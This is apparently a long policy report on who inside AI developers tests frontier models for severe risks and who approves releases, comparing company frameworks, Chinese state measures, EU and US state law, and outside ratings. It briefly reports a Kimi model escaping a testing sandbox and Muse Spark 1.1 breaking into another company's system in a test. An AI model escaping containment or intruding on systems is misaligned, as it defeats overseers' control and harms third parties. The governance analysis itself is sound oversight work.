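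The red lines are the only fixed limit that could prevent this. The Bulgarian-language article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports DeepSeek's statement that they rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. That is a fair description of the state of the science, but it makes the limits only as reliable as the experts, whom press accounts of the policy don't identify. Those accounts mention a comparison with the red lines for the middle and upper tiers, but only a safety assessment for L1.

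### The committee

The ethics committee oversees and carries out DeepSeek's policy. It has a chair, two vice-chairs and at least four other members, whom DeepSeek will draw from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary.

DeepSeek's committee draws on more departments than Meta's two decision-makers, so a lawyer or a security specialist at least has a seat when the decision is made. But a committee of the minimum size would have only one person from each of the seven teams, and the people who build, sell and run the models could outnumber the security member. None of the seven would need to know any virology, and if the two virologists disagreed about Heron, the committee would decide whether to invite an outside expert.

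Yicai Global doesn't report who sits on the committee, whether it decides by majority, whether DeepSeek's chief executive can overrule it, or who assigns the tiers. Who assigns the tiers may matter more than the voting rule, because a model that staff place in L1 doesn't need the committee's approval. Amazon's framework has the same weakness.

DeepSeek's committee may exist partly to meet a legal requirement. On 2 April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. DeepSeek's committee is new and has the same kind of name.

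However, the law doesn't seem to be why DeepSeek gave the committee this role. The August 2025 draft of the measures focused on matters such as algorithmic bias, robustness and log keeping, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal review *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. It required a second review by experts for projects that merge humans with machines, influence public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions. The last category is close to loss of control, but biological weapons weren't on the list. DeepSeek appears to have given power over the release of weights to a committee it had to create anyway.

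The policy applies to models that DeepSeek hasn't yet released, so in early December the committee had no public record of decisions. DeepSeek was recruiting for its office software and computer-use agent teams, according to TechNode. Those products will add to the committee's work, since an agent that operates a computer raises more questions about hacking and loss of control than a chatbot does.

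### The framework from Shanghai

Before DeepSeek, the only Chinese frontier safety framework came from a state-backed laboratory. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, along with an analysis that used it to assess the risks of various Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran the tests with Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work showed Chinese evaluators moving closer to British and American ones in the risks they studied and the methods they used.

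AI Frontiers considered this a significant step because Chinese institutions had previously paid little attention to strategic deception, autonomous AI research or the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It still considered Chinese risk evaluation far less mature than American or British work.

Unlike the others, this framework comes from outside the companies whose models matter most. Shanghai AI Laboratory can apply it to its own InternLM models but can't oblige Alibaba or DeepSeek to follow it. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand access to other developers' models before launch, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

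This limitation is less serious than it would be in the United States because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. The laboratory needs no permission to download them after release and test them without filters. It does need the developer's cooperation to test them before release, when they could still be held back.

The laboratory probably has the staff to do this work well. It maintains OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks for open and closed models, and researches trustworthy AI and interpretability. But it has a conflict of interest because it develops models and evaluates its competitors, as Paul Triolo, who co-wrote the conference report, also pointed out.

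Concordia AI also does its own monitoring, and in May 2026 it reported that developers' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, an August update found that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Much of the English-language evidence about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, which is well informed but not entirely independent because it works with some of the organisations it describes. For example, it wrote guidance with Z.ai and the framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

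### What the state checks

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must register their models, and regulators carry out security assessments. This is the part of the system with penalties, and it mostly concerns content. According to Mondaq, most penalties for AI services up to 2025 concerned content safety or registration. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operators of companion chatbots, including Zhumengdao, after their virtual characters produced vulgar material.

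Content rules overlap with severe risks. In September 2025 TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published guidance on responding to AI incidents. Under the guidance, providers should immediately report a serious incident that recurs five times in 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the guidance doesn't explicitly address frontier risks but counts sharing hacking techniques as a content incident. A company that builds filters to comply with such rules can also use them to block some dangerous requests.

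A company can satisfy a content rule without learning how dangerous its model is. The regulator checks whether the service gives forbidden answers, while an evaluator working under a framework wants to know what the model could do if its filters failed or somebody removed them, which is always possible with an open-weight model. Chinese rules have mainly covered public online services within the country, as *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reported, and developers have treated the weights they publish on international platforms as research tools. Open-weight releases, which cannot be reversed, have therefore had the least supervision.

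In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, TC260 warns that AI models show signs of improving themselves at an accelerating rate, and asks whether humans will still be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of the technology. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, and separate appendices cover grading risks and managing the risks of agents. TC260 wrote the framework under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which gives it more weight than an ordinary technical document.

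The committee had already moved in this direction with version 2.0, in 2025, which said more about catastrophic risks and open-source models than the first version, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the grade depends on how people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. These criteria work for a hospital chatbot, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know where people will use it or how many will.

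In March 2026 TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting he called for frontier risks to be anticipated. The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber-emergency team, a research institute of the public security ministry and a state centre that evaluates information technology. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agents, safety guardrails, personal data and chatbots that imitate people, but not biological or chemical weapons.

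Binding rules have come closest to addressing severe risks in the regulation of AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a danger and told developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also reported that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

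### CAICT's tests

CAICT is the state body whose testing most resembles a company's own evaluations. Companies register voluntarily for its AI Safety Benchmark. In February 2026, CAICT expanded the benchmark to include what it calls frontier safety, which covers deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It planned to test models in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI couldn't tell when CAICT would test the rest.

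CAICT's published results from 2025 cover 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Z.ai's GLM series. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It anonymises most of its results, so a company and the ministry may know that a model did badly while customers who download it don't.

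Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described new evaluations of coding models by a state-affiliated think tank, almost certainly CAICT, which found that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank acknowledged that advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A developer that took its priorities from the state would have had good reason to test for hacking but little reason to test for loss of control.

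The industry ministry's interests also extend well beyond severe risks. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started to build a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

| State measure | Do companies have to comply? | Does it address severe risks? |
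|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment of public AI services | Yes | Slightly, mainly through rules on forbidden content |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Yes, they must set up a committee | Only if the committee chooses to consider them |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Yes | Partly, through agents that escape control |
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No, it is guidance | Yes, including loss of control |
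| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | No, they register voluntarily | Yes in its design, but only partly in the tests it had announced |

The binding measures at the top of the table mostly concern content and procedure, while the two that address severe risks most directly are voluntary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found a similar mismatch among institutions in both China and the United States, where officials with authority over AI lack the specialist skills to evaluate frontier models and people with those skills often lack authority. State supervision can therefore only partly replace competent assessors inside the companies.

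### ByteDance's two departments

ByteDance has two new departments with safety in their remit, and they do very different work.

ByteDance reportedly formed the first department, for AI data and safety, in August 2026. It has the same rank as Seed and as Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app. Its head is Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. According to TechNode, the department grew out of a data team from 2023 and finds, generates, cleans and checks the data that goes into ByteDance's models. This work matters for safety because developers can keep dangerous material out of a model by removing it from the training data. But none of the reported work involves testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, and the department supplies Seed with data, so it isn't an obvious second line of defence.

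The second, ByteDance's Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, was public by mid-October. It is the closest Chinese equivalent to OpenAI's Preparedness team. Its remit includes AI agent safety and frontier risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. udn's Chinese-language article *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*, relaying a report by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, identifies the department's head as Yan Lin, who reports to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui. ByteDance moved its existing Responsible AI team into the department, along with some members of its chat team.

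Seed also began recruiting ten researchers worldwide, mainly for posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. They will work on safety training at every stage of a model's development, automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools for monitoring and explaining a model's behaviour, test environments for agents, and preparation for new risks. IT Masters Mag's Spanish-language report *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* quotes Seed as calling ten an initial number and promising to fund the work over the long term.

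ByteDance has disclosed more about who does this work than Microsoft or xAI. Seed has also promised the department computing power comparable to that of the teams that build its frontier models, according to The News' *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. If ByteDance keeps that promise, Yan's testers won't struggle to get a week of computing time, as their counterparts at xAI might. But Seed made the promise in a recruitment campaign, where companies have reason to sound generous.

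As at Meta, the person who leads the work on risk answers to the executive who builds the models. ByteDance hasn't said whether Yan can delay a release or appeal to anyone above Wu. It also hasn't published capability thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead the department to object. The department trains models to behave safely and builds the system for evaluating them, so its researchers may end up evaluating their own work. Seed plans to have some of its work independently tested and to collaborate with universities, which could help.

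udn explains that Chinese model developers had previously put most of their safety and alignment work under company-wide security and compliance, and that ByteDance was reportedly the first in the country to give it a separate department. Microsoft seems to have a similar arrangement, which can work if specialists do the testing. At ByteDance, some of the specialists were already there, since the Responsible AI team existed before the reorganisation. What changed is that an outsider can now identify the person in charge.

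### The other developers

Alibaba publishes some of the world's most widely downloaded open-weight models, but little is publicly known about who assesses them. Its principles for AI governance include reliability, safety, privacy and human oversight, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Such principles don't commit Alibaba to a test or a threshold. Its security staff and the Qwen researchers may share the testing, or the Qwen researchers may do most of it. It isn't public which group could stop a release.

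Tencent has an AI safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations. It is organised around the parts of an AI system, whereas a frontier safety framework starts from the catastrophes a model might contribute to. An engineer could follow Tencent's framework to secure a database without assessing whether the model can explain how to make nerve gas.

Both companies have released models with reduced offensive hacking abilities. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has also limited what Kimi can do in cyberattacks. Somebody at each company must have decided that these abilities were dangerous, and probably measured them, before weakening them, so each company has staff who think about at least one severe risk. The companies haven't disclosed who these staff are or whether they apply the same scrutiny to biology.

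Moonshot's experience suggests that outsiders should help assess severe risks. In autumn 2026 the company was conducting a review after researchers got Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, according to Mint. Kimi K3 had also got out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Outsiders found both problems, though Moonshot's own testers may have found others and fixed them before release. Mint doesn't report who was carrying out the review or what it covered.

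MiniMax launched a new flagship model called M4 in the same week as DeepSeek's policy, as TechNode reported, apparently still without a framework.

Z.ai is harder to classify, because some of its staff clearly know what a good framework should contain. They helped Concordia AI write its guidance for open-weight developers, although that guidance doesn't bind Z.ai. In one case, Z.ai kept the most sensitive hacking features of GLM-5.3 for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. So it has people who can assess a severe risk and someone with the authority to limit a release, but it hasn't named them or promised to restrict future models in the same way.

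### A compliance task or unpublished capacity?

Observers disagree about why Chinese developers say so little about who assesses severe risks. One explanation is that they see safety as compliance with government rules, and that few of their staff work on anything the rules don't cover. The other is that they do more safety work than they publish.

Writing with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin reported that conversations at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 had convinced him that the leading Chinese laboratories generally regard safety as an obligation to the government and not as a research priority of its own. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, and misuse of AI for weapons received little attention.

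Some of the people he spoke to blamed American restrictions on chip exports, arguing that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly. This is plausible, since eliciting a model's full capabilities takes a lot of computing power. But the argument also suits companies that want the restrictions lifted, and it doesn't explain why so few developers publish the results of tests that need less of it.

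Triolo came away from the same conference with a different view. He argued that foreigners had looked for a single Chinese equivalent of the UK AI Security Institute and missed a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that share the work. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools, and institutes in Beijing define which risks to test for. Yet nearly all of his evidence concerns organisations outside the big companies. It shows that China has people who can assess severe risks and whom a company could hire or consult, but not that Alibaba or MiniMax has done so.

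Political signals are equally ambiguous. At the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of AI escaping control, his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* casts doubt on whether he meant the same thing as AI safety researchers. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so Chinese speakers and foreign listeners can easily believe they agree when they mean different things.

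A better reason to expect unpublished work is that Chinese developers are expected to report their findings to a ministry. ChinAI, summarising an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, noted that Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reporting to the government. American companies publish partly because California and the European Union require it and partly because customers, journalists and critics compare their reports. A Chinese company that had tested its model thoroughly might see little benefit in telling the public.

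That argument would be stronger if the government asked about severe risks more often. Regulators mainly collect information on content, registration and incidents, so a company could report everything they ask for without testing its model for biological danger. Private reporting also doesn't help people outside China who download the weights.

The compliance explanation probably describes most of these companies better, at least until the autumn of 2026. It matches where they placed their safety staff, what the state required and what visitors heard. It doesn't fit DeepSeek's rules on publishing weights or ByteDance's department, which both go beyond any known legal requirement. It doesn't fit Z.ai's staged release either.

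Outsiders can assess some of the risks of open-weight models themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can download a Qwen or DeepSeek model and test how well it answers questions about viruses. People outside Meta can't do this with Muse Spark unless Meta gives them access. Such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous after its release, but they can't show whether anyone at the company noticed the danger beforehand or had the power to act on it.

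## How do the disclosures measure up against the law and outside ratings?

Five of the eight developers in this table identify a team that tests their models, but only Meta and DeepSeek identify who approves a release. "Named" means an outsider can identify the person, post, team or committee. "Described" means the company mentions somebody without enough detail to tell who it is. In the last column, "named" means the company has given a number, and "described" means it has given a partial number.

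| Developer | Who writes the framework? | Who runs the tests? | Who assigns the risk level? | Who approves release? | Who checks compliance? | How many people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Named | Named | Named | Named | Described | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Named | Named | Not disclosed | Described | Described | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | Not disclosed | Named | Described | Described | Not disclosed | Described |
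| xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Described | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Named | Named | Not disclosed |
| ByteDance | No framework | Named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Described |
| Z.ai | No framework | Named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Named |
| Alibaba | No framework | Described | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

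Some of these entries are generous to the companies. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer only reviews changes to the framework, and the company has named its AI Red Team as the assessor of only one small cyber model. At DeepSeek, the committee that approves releases also oversees compliance, and press accounts of the company's policy don't identify the committee's members. Amazon has named at least ten testers.

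Z.ai's entries come from its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute. The company said it has a Safety Center with at least ten full-time technical staff. They work on "immediate product safety", such as stopping users from getting around a model's refusals, so the team may not assess severe risks. Z.ai also reported an emergency plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and said it had tested its ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours. A rollback would work for its online services but not for weights people have already downloaded.

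Assigning the risk level is the step that depends most on individual judgement, but developers disclose least about who does it. Only Meta identifies these people.

### What the EU Code requires

Amazon and Microsoft signed the whole EU Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which has to prove in some other way that any model covered by the Act complies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

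The European Commission's chapter requires signatories to explain in their frameworks how they allocate responsibility for severe risks. They can divide it to suit their own structure, but following the code's standard arrangement is presumed to be enough. The three signatories' public frameworks compare with that arrangement as follows.

| Responsibility | Standard arrangement | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
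|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Board oversight in general terms | None stated | None stated |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, who pass duties down to managers | Not stated | Probably the senior vice president for model development | Unidentified risk owners |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products | Probably the Executive Officers who run AI governance | Possibly the Chief Security Officer | Possibly whoever does the "legal and compliance reviews" |
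| Assurance | A head of audit, with an internal audit department | Internal audit, without details | None stated | None stated |

xAI's two sentences on governance don't show that it has filled any of the four roles in the standard way. Its reviewers could count as support and monitoring if one of them were an executive with no part in building Grok. Its risk owners could count as owners if they were senior enough. xAI gives neither their rank nor their department.

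Microsoft's approvers, the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)", fit the code better, though they look more like monitors than risk owners. The code expects the people who run research or products to own the risk, and someone without those duties to monitor them. Microsoft's approvers run a governance programme, and the framework doesn't say who owns the risk. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, would be the obvious choice.

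If Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, is one of the approvers, he probably meets the code's independence condition. Kevin Scott might not, because a chief technology officer usually has some responsibility for research or products. Delegation is a bigger problem, because the code lets owners pass duties to managers but expects a member of top management to keep the monitoring role. If the executives delegated an approval to someone inside Microsoft AI, the division would in effect be monitoring itself.

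Amazon's Chief Security Officer works outside the department that builds the models, as a monitor under the code should. But the framework requires staff to inform the officer only once a model has crossed a threshold, which leaves little to monitor before then.

Meta wouldn't meet the standard arrangement either, because its Director of Alignment and Risk works for the executive who builds the models. The code requires signatories' top management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, computing power and access to information to those who manage severe risks. Meta matches the code on resources by promising its Director enough staff, money and computing power, but it makes no such promise about access to information.

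The code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and understand the framework. Outsiders would learn more from such a survey than from most governance sections, but companies don't have to publish the results.

The companies have published fewer risk tiers than the code requires. Signatories must define measurable tiers for four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Microsoft has published no tiers for loss of control or manipulation. Amazon's framework doesn't cover manipulation, and xAI has published no tiers for any risk since June. For the missing risks, the people who assign risk levels at these companies are using unpublished tiers or none.

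### What California and New York require

American state laws are less demanding about who does what. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Under the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer's framework must cover "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". It must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

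New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has matching provisions on both points, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the laws. These provisions don't require a company to name an office-holder, involve its board or separate the people who test a model from those who build it.

xAI's two sentences might therefore be enough for California. The company says that it has internal structures and practices to carry out the framework, which is close to repeating the statute. A stricter reading is possible. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an explanation of the law by a policy research group, says that a framework must include "documentation of governance structures". Saying that structures exist doesn't document them. Microsoft's text would probably pass on either reading, since it sets out what the executives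 receive, what they must judge and what they can decide.

California's penalties may reward vague frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If Meta released a model without the Chief AI Officer's approval, a prosecutor could cite the approval requirement in Meta's framework. xAI's framework contains no comparable requirement.

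SB 53 also covers catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. Amazon's public framework is weak here because it does not commit the company to restricting internal use of a model that crosses a threshold. Amazon may deal with this in a separate document, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their legal duties. SB 53 may not apply to Microsoft's own models yet, since the company probably trained MAI-Thinking-1 with far less computing power than California's threshold.

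SB 53 requires companies to give certain staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law, and to update them every month on the investigation. In its June framework, xAI says only that monitoring "may" include anonymous channels. The law requires one if xAI is a large developer, and xAI has said that it complies with SB 53.

This protection is also limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Those employees are fairly easy to identify at a company with a dedicated preparedness unit, but where the engineers who build a model also test it, an engineer who reports a danger might first have to prove that safety was part of the job.

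Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two laws on checking compliance. The Future of Life Institute, which lists it among state laws in force or due to take effect, says it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. If Illinois enforces it, an outside auditor will have to examine work at Meta, Amazon and xAI that, according to their public frameworks, no separate auditor examines now.

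### What regulators see

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives much more information than the public does. Signatories must send it their complete framework, and any update, within five business days of approval. They must also send a model report by the time they put a model on the EU market. They can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if they send an interim version and the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith.

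The model report would cover several questions that the public can't answer. In it, the company must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. It must also describe the resources and access it gave its own evaluators, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for records of key decisions. Signatories must check at least once a year whether they followed their own framework, and identify any instances where they didn't and why.

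Companies have to publish summaries of the framework and model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore already know who approves a Grok model and how many people tested it. xAI's short governance section shows only what the company tells the public, which the code allows to be very little.

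The AI Office's information has gaps too. These duties cover only models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act, so Microsoft doesn't have to send a model report on MAI-Thinking-1 if the model falls below the threshold. Meta has not committed to sending the code's reports, so what the AI Office learns about Muse Spark depends on how Meta chooses to show that it complies.

It is also unclear how closely anyone reads the material. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and said that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

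California's government receives less. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the bill summary published by the news organisation CalMatters. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A model card can meet this requirement. The public will therefore learn whether outsiders helped with the tests, but not necessarily who inside the company acted on the results.

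### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's July 2026 index covers Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, among others. The institute collected evidence until 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey. Of these five companies, only Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then gave each company letter grades in six areas, which together contain 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, and then averaged the areas to get an overall score, in which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. These are the results that matter most here, with Anthropic and OpenAI for comparison:

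| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |

Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework but finished above xAI overall. Reviewers gave them a little credit in the frameworks area for having dedicated safety teams, but the institute attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek also had no framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, so its F doesn't reflect the policy it published on 3 December 2026.

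*Risk governance* is one of four indicators in the frameworks area. The institute doesn't publish a separate grade for it, but it publishes the evidence reviewers received on who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, board oversight, culture and transparency.

For Meta, this evidence covers the April 2026 framework and records no audit function and no specified board power over releases. One reviewer also complained that Meta did not disclose its thresholds. That criticism is fair for biology but too harsh for cyberattacks, where Meta has published its 75% limit.

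Meta told the institute that it had "substantially implemented" its framework. The survey asked companies that chose this answer to list what was still missing, but Meta's published response doesn't do so. Reviewers also doubted that Meta's staff could speak freely. They found its whistleblower policy reasonable on paper, but said that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. This matters because the framework gives the Director no obvious person to appeal to, so a staff complaint may be the only way for a disagreement to become known outside the company.

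For xAI, the institute used the August 2025 framework, two versions before the current one. The December 2025 version was available, but the June 2026 version took effect after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The evidence sheet states that xAI mentions no audits, although in December 2025 xAI told its risk owners to carry them out. The omission probably made little difference to the grade, because the risk owners would have been auditing their own work. One reviewer concluded that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". That criticism still applies to the June 2026 version.

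The institute's harshest finding about staff is that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Reviewers had less to go on than in earlier editions because xAI, for the first time since the index began, didn't return the survey, which asks companies about their safety teams. Grok's model cards show that someone at xAI tests the model for dangerous abilities, but reviewers couldn't find a group with that as its main job.

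Microsoft, Amazon and ByteDance have no grade. The institute chose companies mainly by their April 2026 position on Arena, a public ranking of AI models, along with their continued investment in frontier models and the need to cover several regions, so the lack of a grade doesn't reflect on their safety work.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues cover more developers, scoring all twelve frameworks published by 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They work or have worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following a scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write.

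The scores were all low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. For risk analysis the figures were 17% and 39%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet. If so, companies could improve fastest in governance, because they can appoint a risk officer or ask their auditors to look at a launch without new research.

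Few companies had documented a dedicated executive risk officer or the involvement of internal auditors. Anthropic scored 75% on the first measure for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve relevant decisions on developing and releasing models. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. The rest, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

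Meta would probably do better on the first of these criteria today, because its 2025 framework referred only to "a leadership team" and the current one includes a Director of Alignment and Risk. Microsoft and xAI have also rewritten their frameworks since then. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 2025 figures are no longer its latest for any company.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company could therefore raise its score by adding a paragraph about a risk officer, even if it gave that person no staff.

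Such results depend heavily on the choice of criteria. An earlier paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F, but gave only sample grades. Stelling and colleagues thought that broad criteria like these, such as "robustness", leave a company unsure what to do. Their own list is more specific, but it commits them to the view that a company should be organised like an airline or a nuclear operator.

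### Where the ratings agree

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers both ranked Anthropic first. Both found that companies rarely make clear who has the final say, that independent checks are rare, and that thresholds often depend on words such as "acceptable". The two assessments are not independent confirmations, because SaferAI gave the institute its framework indicators and the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings, although the institute's reviewers did their own grading.

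Both ratings also depend on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Neither rating draws on the confidential reports that signatories send to the AI Office.

Neither SaferAI nor the institute credits Amazon for its best evidence, which is in its evaluation reports. SaferAI's scores cover only the frameworks, and the institute considers model reports but doesn't grade Amazon.

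## Have these arrangements ever changed a release?

Ratings mostly measure what companies have written down. A delayed or restricted launch is better evidence of who has authority inside a company, because the company gave something up. Among Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers, the clearest case of a framework affecting a release is Muse Spark, which Meta rated high risk for biological weapons in April 2026 and then released with safeguards. No framework is publicly known to have made any of them postpone a launch. When they held something back, they didn't cite a framework, and some releases went ahead without any visible constraint.

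| Case | Date | Who decided | Reason given | Did the company cite a framework? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta releases Muse Spark with safeguards | April 2026 | Chief AI Officer and Director set the risk level; final approver unclear | High biological risk before safeguards | Yes | Company applied a framework rule |
| Meta delays its Muse agent | Several months, to September 2026 | Not disclosed | Safety and security | No | Executives acted outside the framework |
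| Meta releases the Muse agent | 8 September 2026 | Zuckerberg, reportedly | Muse was ready | No | Executive acted outside the framework |
| Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into another company's system in a test | Disclosed 5 August 2026 | Not applicable | Contractor's error | No | No constraint visible |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a model report | July 2025 | Not disclosed | None | Only in August | No constraint visible |
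| Z.ai holds back the weights of GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Not disclosed | Hacking ability | No, it has none | Company acted without a framework |
| Moonshot limits Kimi's hacking ability | By October 2026 | Not disclosed | Not known | No, it has none | Company acted without a framework |
| Microsoft restricts MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to approved customers | July 2026 | Not disclosed | Not known | No | Unclear |

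### Muse Spark

The Muse Spark launch is the best evidence that a framework can work at one of these companies, because Meta's report describes staff following the framework's steps in order before the launch. When Meta published the framework, it promised to deploy only models that met its standards.

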